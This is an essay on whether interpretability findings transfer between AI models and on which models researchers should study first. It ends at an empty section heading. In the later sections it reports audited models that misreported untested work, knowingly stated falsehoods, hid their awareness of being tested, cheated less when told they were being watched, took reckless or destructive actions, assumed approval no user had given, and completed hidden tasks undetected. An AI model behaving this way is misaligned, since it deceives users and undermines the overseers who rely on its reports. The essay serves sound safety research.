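# Does understanding a few AI models help us understand the rest? Universality and the choice of models for interpretability research

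## What universality claims and why it affects the choice of models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings of trained neural networks, with the aim of finding out how they compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, which then sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Much of the interest in the field comes from AI safety, because researchers hope to find dangerous tendencies inside a model before they show in its behaviour.

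Interpretability research is slow and there are many models, so it matters a great deal whether what we learn about one network applies to others. The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks learn the same internal parts. If that is right, careful study of a few models could teach us about most of them. Otherwise, each model needs its own study, and researchers have to decide which to study first.

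### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

An image-recognition network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, activate strongly when a curved edge crosses their part of the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) uses these curve detectors as its leading example. Each one responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

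In a simple made-up example, such a detector responds to arches, and an earlier layer contains neurons that respond to short straight lines at particular places and angles. The arch neuron multiplies each of those neurons' activations by a weight, adds the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weight is +1 for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right, and −1 for a level line on the left or on the right. An arch then produces 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A straight horizontal line produces 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs zero.

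The real curve detectors follow the same logic with more inputs. Olah and colleagues traced them mainly to line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects a crude detector to a full one. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along that curve. The team then used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the learned one.

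A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a particular orientation. The line detectors, the curve detector and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal condition to the definition of a feature. A feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and raising or suppressing that activation should also change the behaviour connected with the concept.

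A feature can be spread across many neurons. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They explained this by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can fit only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so the features interfere only a little.

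If features are directions that overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to pull them apart. The usual one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one input.

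Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried this on the same network, using an SAE with eight features for every neuron it described in the curve-detector layer. The SAE found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. It also split a neuron that responds to two very different curves into three main features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the other two grew. So the features found depend on both the network and the SAE's settings.

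Researchers have recently begun to dispute whether the tool is needed. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the *Zoom In* team, which included Cammarata, misread its evidence for superposition and that most single neurons are understandable as they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output rather than what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most current tools still work with learned features or directions. The dispute matters for universality because anyone who compares two models must first decide what to count as their parts. An apparent mismatch can come from the models or from how the researcher divided them into parts.

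### The hypothesis and its reach

*Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third is the universality hypothesis.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the border between fine and coarse patterns, in several image networks of different design, and also in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. But two neurons in different networks can fire on the same pictures and still detect different features, such as fur texture and dog bodies. They said a proper demonstration would have to characterise several features closely, show that those same features appear in many models,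 and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but could not tell whether simple visual features were typical or an exception.

How much the hypothesis claims depends on what "different models" means. Strad's introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum asks whether the similarity extends across training data, sizes, architectures, languages and even media such as audio and video. The weakest claim covers training runs that differ only in the random starting values of their weights. Progressively stronger claims cover models with different sizes, then different training data, then different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections). The strongest claim in common use covers models from different developers, which usually differ in all these respects and in training details that the companies do not publish.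 This order is rough, but evidence for the weaker claims does not settle whether the strongest is true.

The question of universality excludes comparisons within one lineage, meaning a base model and the models fine-tuned from it (trained further for a particular purpose). The fine-tuned models start from the base model's learned weights, so similarities within a lineage are much less surprising and tell us little about what separate training runs have in common.

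### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, any two models with similar training develop matching features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Clock arithmetic makes the difference concrete. A network can add the hours $a$ and $b$ on a twelve-hour clock by turning each into a rotation, combining the two rotations, and scoring every possible answer $c$ by

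$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right hour. The speed of rotation $\omega$ can be one full turn per twelve hours, but five full turns per twelve hours would serve equally well. Take two networks, one for each speed. They add by the same method, and a researcher who understood the first would know what to look for in the second. The particular quantities inside them differ all the same, and labels made for one would be wrong for the other. Chughtai and colleagues found roughly this pattern in small networks that they trained on a family of related problems.

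Barez and colleagues define weak and strong universality differently. They count models as weakly universal if they share algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even in different internal encodings, and as strongly universal only if the internal representations themselves converge. They therefore list recurring features and circuits as support for the weak form, while under Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 definitions the same findings would support the strong form. As a result, the statement that the evidence favours weak universality can mean different things. The 2023 definitions are more useful for choosing which models to study because they depend on whether the detailed parts recur. Barez and colleagues point out that if only the general method recurs, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

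Two models can also share a feature but represent it in different coordinates. The main channel through which the layers of a language model pass information has no built-in axes, so one could rotate its coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two training runs learn the same features, with directions that differ only by such a rotation. It predicts that tools defined on activations will carry over better than tools defined on weights. For choosing models, this is close to strong universality, because researchers can estimate a rotation from data but cannot match features that one of the models lacks.

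### The fork in *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would survive if universality turned out to be false, but that it would have to become a different kind of research. By analogy, if every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up studying cells in general and study only a few important species. Similarly, if the anatomies of different animals were unrelated, hardly anyone would study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals.

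If universality holds in its strongest form for neural networks, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for them in each model they study. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate possibilities, in which some lessons transfer between models and others have to be learned from scratch.

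*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) raised the same two possibilities for language models. It pointed out that people who studied these models already assumed some universality. For instance, they widely accepted that many language models contain components that direct attention from each word to the one before it.

The comparison with biology is weak in one respect. Species have similar cells because they descend from common ancestors, but separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them must have another cause. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, mention two candidates: biases inherent in neural networks, and "natural abstractions", concepts that any learning system would arrive at because of how the world is. Under either explanation, networks could be similar in how they represent curves but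 not in how they represent something more abstract.

Chughtai and colleagues revised these alternatives in two ways. They advised that, if universality fails, the field should build automated techniques that scale to the models people care about. Researchers could then study more than a handful of models, provided that automation made each study take little enough effort. They also thought that, even if strong universality fails, there might still be a periodic table in the form of a catalogue of possible features, some of which each network learns. Researchers with such a catalogue would know which features a new model might contain, but they would still have to look inside to see which ones it does contain.

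### What can carry over from one model to another

For safety, the key measure is coverage, the share of important models whose safety-relevant workings people understand well enough to act on. If there are twenty important models and researchers understand two of them, coverage is 10%, no matter how deeply they understand those two. If the findings turn out to hold for eight more, coverage is 50%. A complete account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 does not increase coverage, because no safety decision depends on them.

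To cover more models without studying each one in full, researchers have to rely on transfer, which means reusing a finding, label or tool from one model on another and checking that it still holds. The model they study in depth is called a reference model, and several of these form a reference panel. The model they apply the results to is called a target model. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says that transfer between models could dramatically reduce the effort of analysis, but it lists the question of when insights transfer at all as an open problem.

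Of the things that might transfer between models, methods transfer most easily, and a method can be useful on every model even if universality is false. Sparse autoencoders had already worked on language models when Gorton applied them to a ten-year-old image network. They worked there too, although Gorton could not use anything learned about the features of language models to predict what the image network would contain.

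Applying a method to one model produces tools and labels, such as a trained SAE, a written description of what a feature responds to, or a direction that makes a model refuse requests. These carry over to a target model only if it has something that corresponds to them and researchers can find the correspondence. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a map fitted on unlabelled prompts to move a refusal direction and two measuring tools between models in 110 pairings. How much carried over depended on which prompts they used to fit the map. An obvious measure of what does not carry over is the residual, the part of a target model's activations that cannot be reconstructed from the features found in reference models.

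Conclusions are statements about a particular model, for example that it detects curves with a certain circuit, or that a certain internal signal comes before its false answers. Of the things that might transfer to a second model, conclusions require the two models to have the most in common. A tool for recognising false answers might work perfectly on the second model but show that it gives them in different circumstances, in which case the tool has transferred without the conclusion. Similarly, conclusions drawn from model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it, may not hold for a model that acquired the behaviour by accident.

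Researchers with limited time can respond to this uncertainty in four main ways. The first is to study a small reference panel in depth and apply the findings to the rest. The second is to start with frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The third is to prioritize misalignment-prone models, which pursue unintended or harmful aims more often than others in tests or use. The fourth is to draw a sample of models, or pick whichever models suit the question at hand.

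## The view that a few well-studied models can cover the rest

Chris Olah, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, argued for this view in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared image networks to animals, which have very similar anatomies. He found it most remarkable that circuits recur across networks as well as features, with the same weights connecting the same kinds of neurons.

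If that is right, a researcher who starts studying a new model is like a vet who knows dogs well and has to treat a wolf. The vet expects the heart and lungs to be in the usual places, and can spend the time on what is unusual about the wolf.

The experiments by Chughtai and colleagues show how a periodic table of features might work. They trained small networks to take two reshuffles of five objects and name the single reshuffle that has the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians have a complete list of the basic ways to represent such reshuffles as grids of numbers that one can multiply, and it has six entries apart from a trivial one. Each trained network used some of the six, most often two, and the choice varied between training runs.

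Each entry on the list predicts a particular pattern in the network's outputs. Someone with the list can therefore find out which entries a network uses by correlating its outputs with the six known patterns, without analyzing its internals. In the network the team studied most closely, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51 for two of the entries and zero for the other four.

No theorem gives a complete list for language. Researchers would have to compile the list from the models they had studied, and it might lack entries that matter in a new model.

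By 2026 the argument had become more practical, because researchers were tired of repeating the same work for each model. To label the features of one model, they train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A language model then describes what those texts have in common. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, a second language model uses the description to predict where the feature will activate on new text. If the predictions are poor, the feature needs a new description.

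Researchers usually repeat all this work for each new model. Wu and Che (2026) complain in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* that the current tooling "restarts from scratch every release." In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give the example of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models with millions of features that need descriptions. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) make the same complaint in *One Adapter Pair per Model* about other tools, such as probes, small classifiers that read a property of the input from a model's activations.

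Wu and Che think most of this repetition is unnecessary. A feature's meaning and what activates it do not change when a new model comes out, so researchers can work them out once. For the new model, they need to learn only how strongly it uses each known feature and what it does that the reference models do not. The reference models also give auditors something to compare against. An auditor who has studied only one model cannot tell whether an odd feature is peculiar to that model or present in all of them.

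The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that researchers have demonstrated universality only in toy models and for specific tasks.

### How much transfer could save

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. Suppose the field has a budget of $B = 100$ units, a full study of one model uses $F = 10$, and $N = 200$ models matter equally. (Real models do not, but equal weights keep the arithmetic simple.) The budget allows ten full studies, which cover 5% of the models if findings do not transfer between models.

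Now suppose that researchers study $R = 4$ reference models in full, at a cost of 40. They spend the other 60 units on attaching target models, which means fitting the existing features and labels to each new model. If that costs $a = 0.5$ per model, they can attach 120. Finally, suppose that a share $s = 0.8$ of each target's workings carries over from the reference models. The total is

$$R + s \times \frac{B - RF}{a} = 4 + 0.8 \times 120 = 100$$

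model-equivalents, where five models that researchers understand to four-fifths count as four. Coverage is 50%, ten times as much as without transfer.

This figure gives credit for partial understanding. If researchers must also study the missing fifth of each target, and if the cost is proportional to what is missing, each target costs

$$a + (1 - s)F = 0.5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.5$$

The 60 units are then enough for 24 targets. With the four reference models, that makes 28 models, or 14% of the total. Transfer still helps, but the gain falls from tenfold to 2.8-fold.

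The result depends heavily on $s$, as the table shows for the same budget and costs.

| Share that carries over | Model-equivalents, with credit for partial understanding | Models that researchers understand in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64 (32%) | 14 (7%) |
| 0.80 | 100 (50%) | 28 (14%) |
| 0.90 | 112 (56%) | 44 (22%) |
| 0.95 | 118 (59%) | 64 (32%) |
| 0.99 | 123 (61%) | 104 (52%) |

Once transfer is fairly good, improving it further hardly changes the middle column but changes the last column a lot. As transfer rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the number of models that researchers understand in full nearly quadruples.

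Making attachment easier helps much less than raising $s$. If attachment took no effort, each target would still need 2 units of further study at $s = 0.8$, and the total would rise only from 28 models to 34. Raising $s$ to 0.9 instead would bring it to 44. These figures assume that the effort of further study is proportional to what is missing, which could be wrong. The missing part may take less effort if labels for everything around it make it easier to study, or more if it was missed because it is hard.

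Because the calculation keeps $s$ fixed, it gives no reason to study four reference models instead of one. A single reference model would leave enough money to attach 180 targets, for a total of 145 model-equivalents. A larger panel is worth its cost only if it raises $s$, which it should do if each reference model has some features that the others lack.

Nobody has measured $s$ for a whole model, and the closest available figures differ widely. Wu and Che's reference features left 59% and 73% of the variation in activations unexplained in two models outside the panel, so by that measure $s$ was about 0.4 and 0.3. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variation that separate SAEs explained in the four models it was trained on. The two measures are not comparable, because separate SAEs also leave part of a model unexplained, and only Wu and Che's figures count that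 part as missing.

### When the missing part is the dangerous part

Knowing four-fifths of a model might add nothing to coverage, because that may not be enough to act on. If the missing fifth always contains something that a safety decision depends on, the plan covers only the four reference models and none of the 120 attached models. The same budget would have covered ten models without any transfer.

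In a less extreme case, everything relevant to safety lies within the familiar part for some proportion $q$ of the targets. The plan then covers $4 + 120q$ models, which is more than ten as soon as $q$ exceeds 5%. That threshold is low, but researchers also have to know which targets are safe to act on.

The catalogue may miss what is new in a model. In the same interview, Olah described CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions. Its early layers contained much the same features as those of other image networks, but near the end Olah's team found much more abstract neurons, unlike any they had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana". A catalogue based on the older networks would have covered CLIP's early layers well but missed these neurons.

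Averages can hide such gaps. Ognev and colleagues point out that their measures average over tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and so give little weight to rare ones. If a model misbehaves on one input in ten thousand, a shared dictionary could lose the feature responsible and score almost the same. They also acknowledge that a dictionary could do well on all of their measures even if its labels failed to transfer.

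Supporters of reference models can reply that the residual shows researchers where to look for what the panel misses, which is how Wu and Che use it. This works for anything peculiar to the target, but not for faults that the whole panel shares, because, as Wu and Che note, such mechanisms look normal. If every reference model flatters its users, flattery will not show up in a target's residual. Researchers would catch it only if they had already recognised it as a problem when they studied the panel.

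### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers seem to need to study a target before they can know whether a finding applies to it, but transferring the finding was supposed to save them that work. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which is about how biologists and social scientists apply results from one population to another. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott asks what justifies the extrapolation if nobody has confirmed the finding in the target, and what use it was to study anything else if somebody has.

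Steel's main example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but studies did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but that is only a correlation, and an experiment on people would be unethical. So scientists had to work out whether humans are more like rats or more like mice in this respect.

One approach is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. With aflatoxins, this gives one answer if you start from rats and the opposite if you start from mice. Trott adds that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they are then unaware of any differences. A stricter approach is to extrapolate only when the same mechanism is at work in rats and humans, but finding that out seems to require studying the mechanism in humans. One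 could also treat the result from rats as a hypothesis to test in humans, but people study rats because they cannot run that test.

Interpretability has the same difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that when researchers find a circuit in one language model, they have no clear principles for deciding which other models contain it. Even the meaning of "the same circuit" is unclear, because two circuits might do the same job, sit at the same depth in the network, appear at the same stage of training, connect to similar components, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

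Models can develop the same kind of component in different places. Trott studied attention heads, which move information between words, and focused on those that attend to the previous token. In small models that differed only in their random starting values, these heads appeared at very similar stages of training, but their positions varied more. Someone who looked for them only in the layer where the reference model had them could wrongly conclude that they were absent.

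### Replacing a full study with a cheap check

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms*, an article on animal experiments, also proposes. Scientists first work out the whole causal chain in the animal they can study. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. Late stages are especially informative. If any difference at the second or third stage must also show up at the fourth, scientists need to compare only the fourth.

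The first phase of aflatoxin metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, a product of the poison binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

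The circle is easier to avoid with neural networks than with people, because anyone who has a model's weights can examine and experiment on it. The only obstacle to a full study is its cost. In the illustrative budget, a full study costs 10 units and attachment costs 0.5, so a reliable check would be worth running even if it cost several times as much as attachment. Outside researchers who cannot see inside a company's model are worse off, because tools of this kind need access to activations.

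Before attaching a model to their system, Kim and colleagues run a quick check of whether it is compatible. They fit a linear map from its activations to those of a reference model, then test whether the map can pick out the matching text from 4,096 candidates. The models they tried scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, which made the compatible ones easy to identify. For one compatible model, using about 10,000 matched positions in unlabelled text to attach it worked almost as well as using ten times as many.

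This check shows that two models represent ordinary text in corresponding ways, but not that a particular finding about safety carries over. Two models could represent the meaning of nearly every text similarly and still use that information differently. Ognev and colleagues found some evidence of this, since descriptions of features transferred between models better than the features' effects on behaviour did. By Steel's standard, the check should come as late in the causal chain as possible. If suppressing a certain feature stops a reference model from giving deliberately false answers, researchers could suppress the corresponding feature in the target model and see whether its false answers stop too.

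Even a successful comparison establishes less than a full study would. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, points out that Steel's argument justifies concluding that a cause also has its effect in the target population. It does not reveal the mechanism there, since different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of results. Likewise, if suppressing the feature makes false answers rarer in the target model, the feature contributes to them, but the target may have a second way of producing them that the reference model lacks. Researchers could look for one by counting the false answers that remain after suppression, but they would still miss any mechanism that their test prompts never trigger.

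## The view that the most capable models should be studied first

Olah also contributed much to the argument for starting with frontier models. In the 2021 interview that included the comparison with animal anatomy, Olah explained why a group of researchers had just left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which would train very large models and study their safety. The two positions are compatible because networks can share most of their parts and still differ in the ones that matter for safety.

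Olah thought people would keep building larger models unless something dramatic happened. Large models also seemed to differ in kind from small ones, so some safety problems would appear only in large models. But researchers who depend on other people's models are one to three years behind the frontier, and by then the problems have changed. Olah concluded that safety researchers have to study the largest models and work closely with the people who train them.

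The case for studying the most capable models first depends largely on the claim that large models differ in kind from small ones. Olah gave the example of some of the largest language models answering questions wrongly when they demonstrably knew the right answers. He thought "bullshit" might be a more accurate word for this than "lying". Small models also give wrong answers, but they struggle to say anything coherent, so researchers can't use them to study the difference between ignorance and dishonesty.

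The behaviour still occurs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports a test of how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. (Fable and Mythos are the same network with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively.) In one example, Mythos 5.1 was instructed to assert that the moon landing was faked. The model noted in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but complied because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

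However, researchers no longer need a frontier model to study this, because small open models in 2026 are more capable than the largest models of 2021. Olah's argument still holds only if new kinds of behaviour keep appearing in the largest models first. Olah gave a reason to expect that they will. A model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as it grows, but particular abilities, such as arithmetic, can appear abruptly, probably because the underlying circuit changes. But Olah also hoped to find regular trends that would let people predict a large model's safety from smaller ones. If such trends exist, researchers should study a range of sizes.

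Olah used the argument to defend building large models as well as studying them. Someone who thinks that Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race can reject the case for building them and still agree that, once they exist, interpretability researchers should start with them.

### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might not be ready in time. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

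Amodei wants a "brain scan" for new models that would be very likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around the safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI scans before and after treatment.

The comparison supports looking inside the newest model, since doctors diagnose a patient from that patient's own scan. But doctors learn to read scans by studying those of other patients, and Amodei does not claim that all research must be done on the most capable models. He encourages academics to join the field partly because much of the work does not need huge computing resources.

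In 2025 a full scan was a long way off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. That could be a reason to hurry, or to doubt that anyone can scan a frontier model in time.

### What developers look for before release

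Anthropic now uses interpretability on new models before it releases them. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it tried several methods, including SAE features, as practical tools for investigating behaviour. It also used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), made up of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. This training does not directly reward readable or true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

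Anthropic wants to know whether a model thinks it is in a test, because if it does, its good behaviour may not continue outside the test. NLAs revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test without saying so. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports such unspoken awareness in about 6.5% of the turns in the company's behavioural audit of its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

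Anthropic also asks whether a model is aware that it is doing something wrong. Features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active while an early version of Mythos Preview exploited a trick that it called "sneaky". The next version, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

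For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and told it to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code in that session. At those words, the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases, the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it, or represented the user as having given approval when the user had not.

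This is useful, but it reveals much less than a brain scan would. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so the method mainly helped to explain misbehaviour the company knew about. It could easily have missed a dangerous tendency that never showed in behaviour. Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment in the results.

In November, Anthropic reported a score from 1 to 10 for each transcript in its audit of Mythos 5.2. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 6.5% for Mythos Preview is not comparable because it is a share of turns. cheema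 complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, it is hard to decide how far to trust the rest of the audit.

These analyses matter more as models become harder to monitor from the outside. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. OpenAI, which relies mainly on alignment training and uses monitoring as a further layer, reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

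### Findings that expire

A frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, followed by Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. They came nine to twelve weeks apart.

Suppose a model's successor arrives ten weeks after the model's release. A two-week study that begins on release day leaves eight weeks to use the results while the model is still the newest. An eight-week study leaves two weeks, and a twelve-week study finishes after the successor arrives. People may keep using the old model, but the argument for studying frontier models no longer applies to it.

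Some findings do expire this quickly. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. In Fable 5.2, it cut cheating from 34% to 7%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but anyone who assumed the Fable 5.1 finding would hold for the next version would have been wrong within ten weeks.

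Developers can start studying a model before its release, but then they study an unfinished model. The NLA analysis of Mythos 5.1 used only activations from an early snapshot. Outside testers have the same problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before the release.

I think the best reply is that a finding only has to last as long as the decision that depends on it. If researchers find that a model conceals its mistakes, the developer can retrain it or hold it back, and the study was worthwhile even if we learn nothing from it about the next model. This argument works for quick checks before release, but it is a weak defence of slow, detailed work on circuits unless researchers also learn something about later models from that work. Anthropic did describe the problems it found in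 Mythos 5.1 as consistent with those in earlier models, so researchers don't have to relearn everything for each new model.

### Who can look inside

Most interpretability methods require a model's weights or activations, which the leading American companies keep private for their best models. Even evaluators whom a company invites may not get them. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. For ten business days, it could also send the model prompts and read its reasoning. This access gave METR evidence about the model's research abilities, which it was assessing, but was not enough to train a sparse autoencoder, which requires the model's activations.

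As a result, outsiders mostly have to trust a developer's interpretability findings. For example, cheema could point out that a figure was missing from Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2, but could not look at the model's activations to work out the figure.

Supporters can answer that the view concerns which models to study, not who should study them. Developers can study their own models, while everyone else studies the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are some months behind the frontier. At one release every ten weeks, a lag of six months would amount to two or three releases. Six months is still much less than the one to three years that Olah estimated in 2021, but that estimate included the time needed to build tools and learn to work with a large model, which outsiders still need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made this work easier by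 releasing their training code and NLAs for popular open models.

But this division of labour brings back the problem of transfer. An outsider who studies an open model because it resembles a closed one has to assume that findings carry over from one developer's models to another's. As another solution, Olah suggested learning from fields such as particle physics, where many laboratories share equipment that none of them could afford alone. Outside researchers could similarly work on frontier models if companies found a safe way to give them access.

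### The cost of size

Large models are also harder to study. By Olah's estimate, the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood in 2021 contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Automation has since sped up much of the work, but the tools themselves have become very large.

An SAE dictionary shows why. Each feature's direction consists of one number for every dimension of the activations, so $m$ features in a space of $n$ dimensions need $n \times m$ numbers. Suppose that $n$ is 10,000. Then the directions for 30 million features take

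$$10{,}000 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 300 \text{ billion}$$

numbers, and a billion features would take 10 trillion. Storing the activations is a problem too. At two bytes per number, one activation vector takes 20 kilobytes, so 50 billion of them fill a petabyte.

Anthropic's researchers have run into both problems. In an article about a discussion among them, Strad explains that SAEs for small models fit on a single graphics processor, but those for commercial models had to be split across several. Shuffling petabytes of data also became such a bottleneck that the team redesigned the procedure. NLAs are hard to scale too, because both of their parts start as copies of the target model, so a developer making one for a frontier model has to train two more models of the same size.

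A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford this, but a university usually cannot. The earlier illustrative budget treated all models as equally important. If a frontier model matters ten times as much as a small one, those who can pay get better value from studying it, even at four times the cost, unless the small model would teach them most of the same things.

### Why universality could still be true

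This last condition is what decides the matter. Suppose that a full study costs 10 units for a small model and 40 for a frontier model, and that it costs 0.5 to check whether the small model's findings hold for the large one. Let $p$ be the chance that they do. Researchers who start small always pay 10.5, and pay another 40 if the findings fail to transfer. Their expected cost is

$$10.5 + (1 - p) \times 40$$

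compared with 40 for going straight to the frontier model. Starting small therefore costs less if $p$ is above about 26%. If the frontier study cost only 20, the threshold would be about 53%, and if it cost 100, it would be about 11%. So the more it costs to study large models, the less reliable transfer has to be for small models to be the better place to start.

The calculation assumes that the check is reliable. If the check misses a dangerous mechanism that exists only in the large model, the researchers save 30 units but fail to cover the model. The calculation also leaves out timing, which matters because researchers can study a small model before the next frontier model exists.

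In practice, Anthropic relies on both kinds of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with the company's earlier models as one argument that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. But the report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

The case for frontier models therefore requires only that transfer from smaller to larger models be unreliable, which is compatible with universality. If every feature of a small model recurred in a large one that also had features of its own, a catalogue made from the small model would still miss the new features, as with the abstract neurons in CLIP. A catalogue of the large model would include everything in the small one, so transfer in that direction would work much better. Frontier models would then also be the best reference models, at least for researchers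 who could get access to them.

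## The view that the models most prone to misalignment should be studied first

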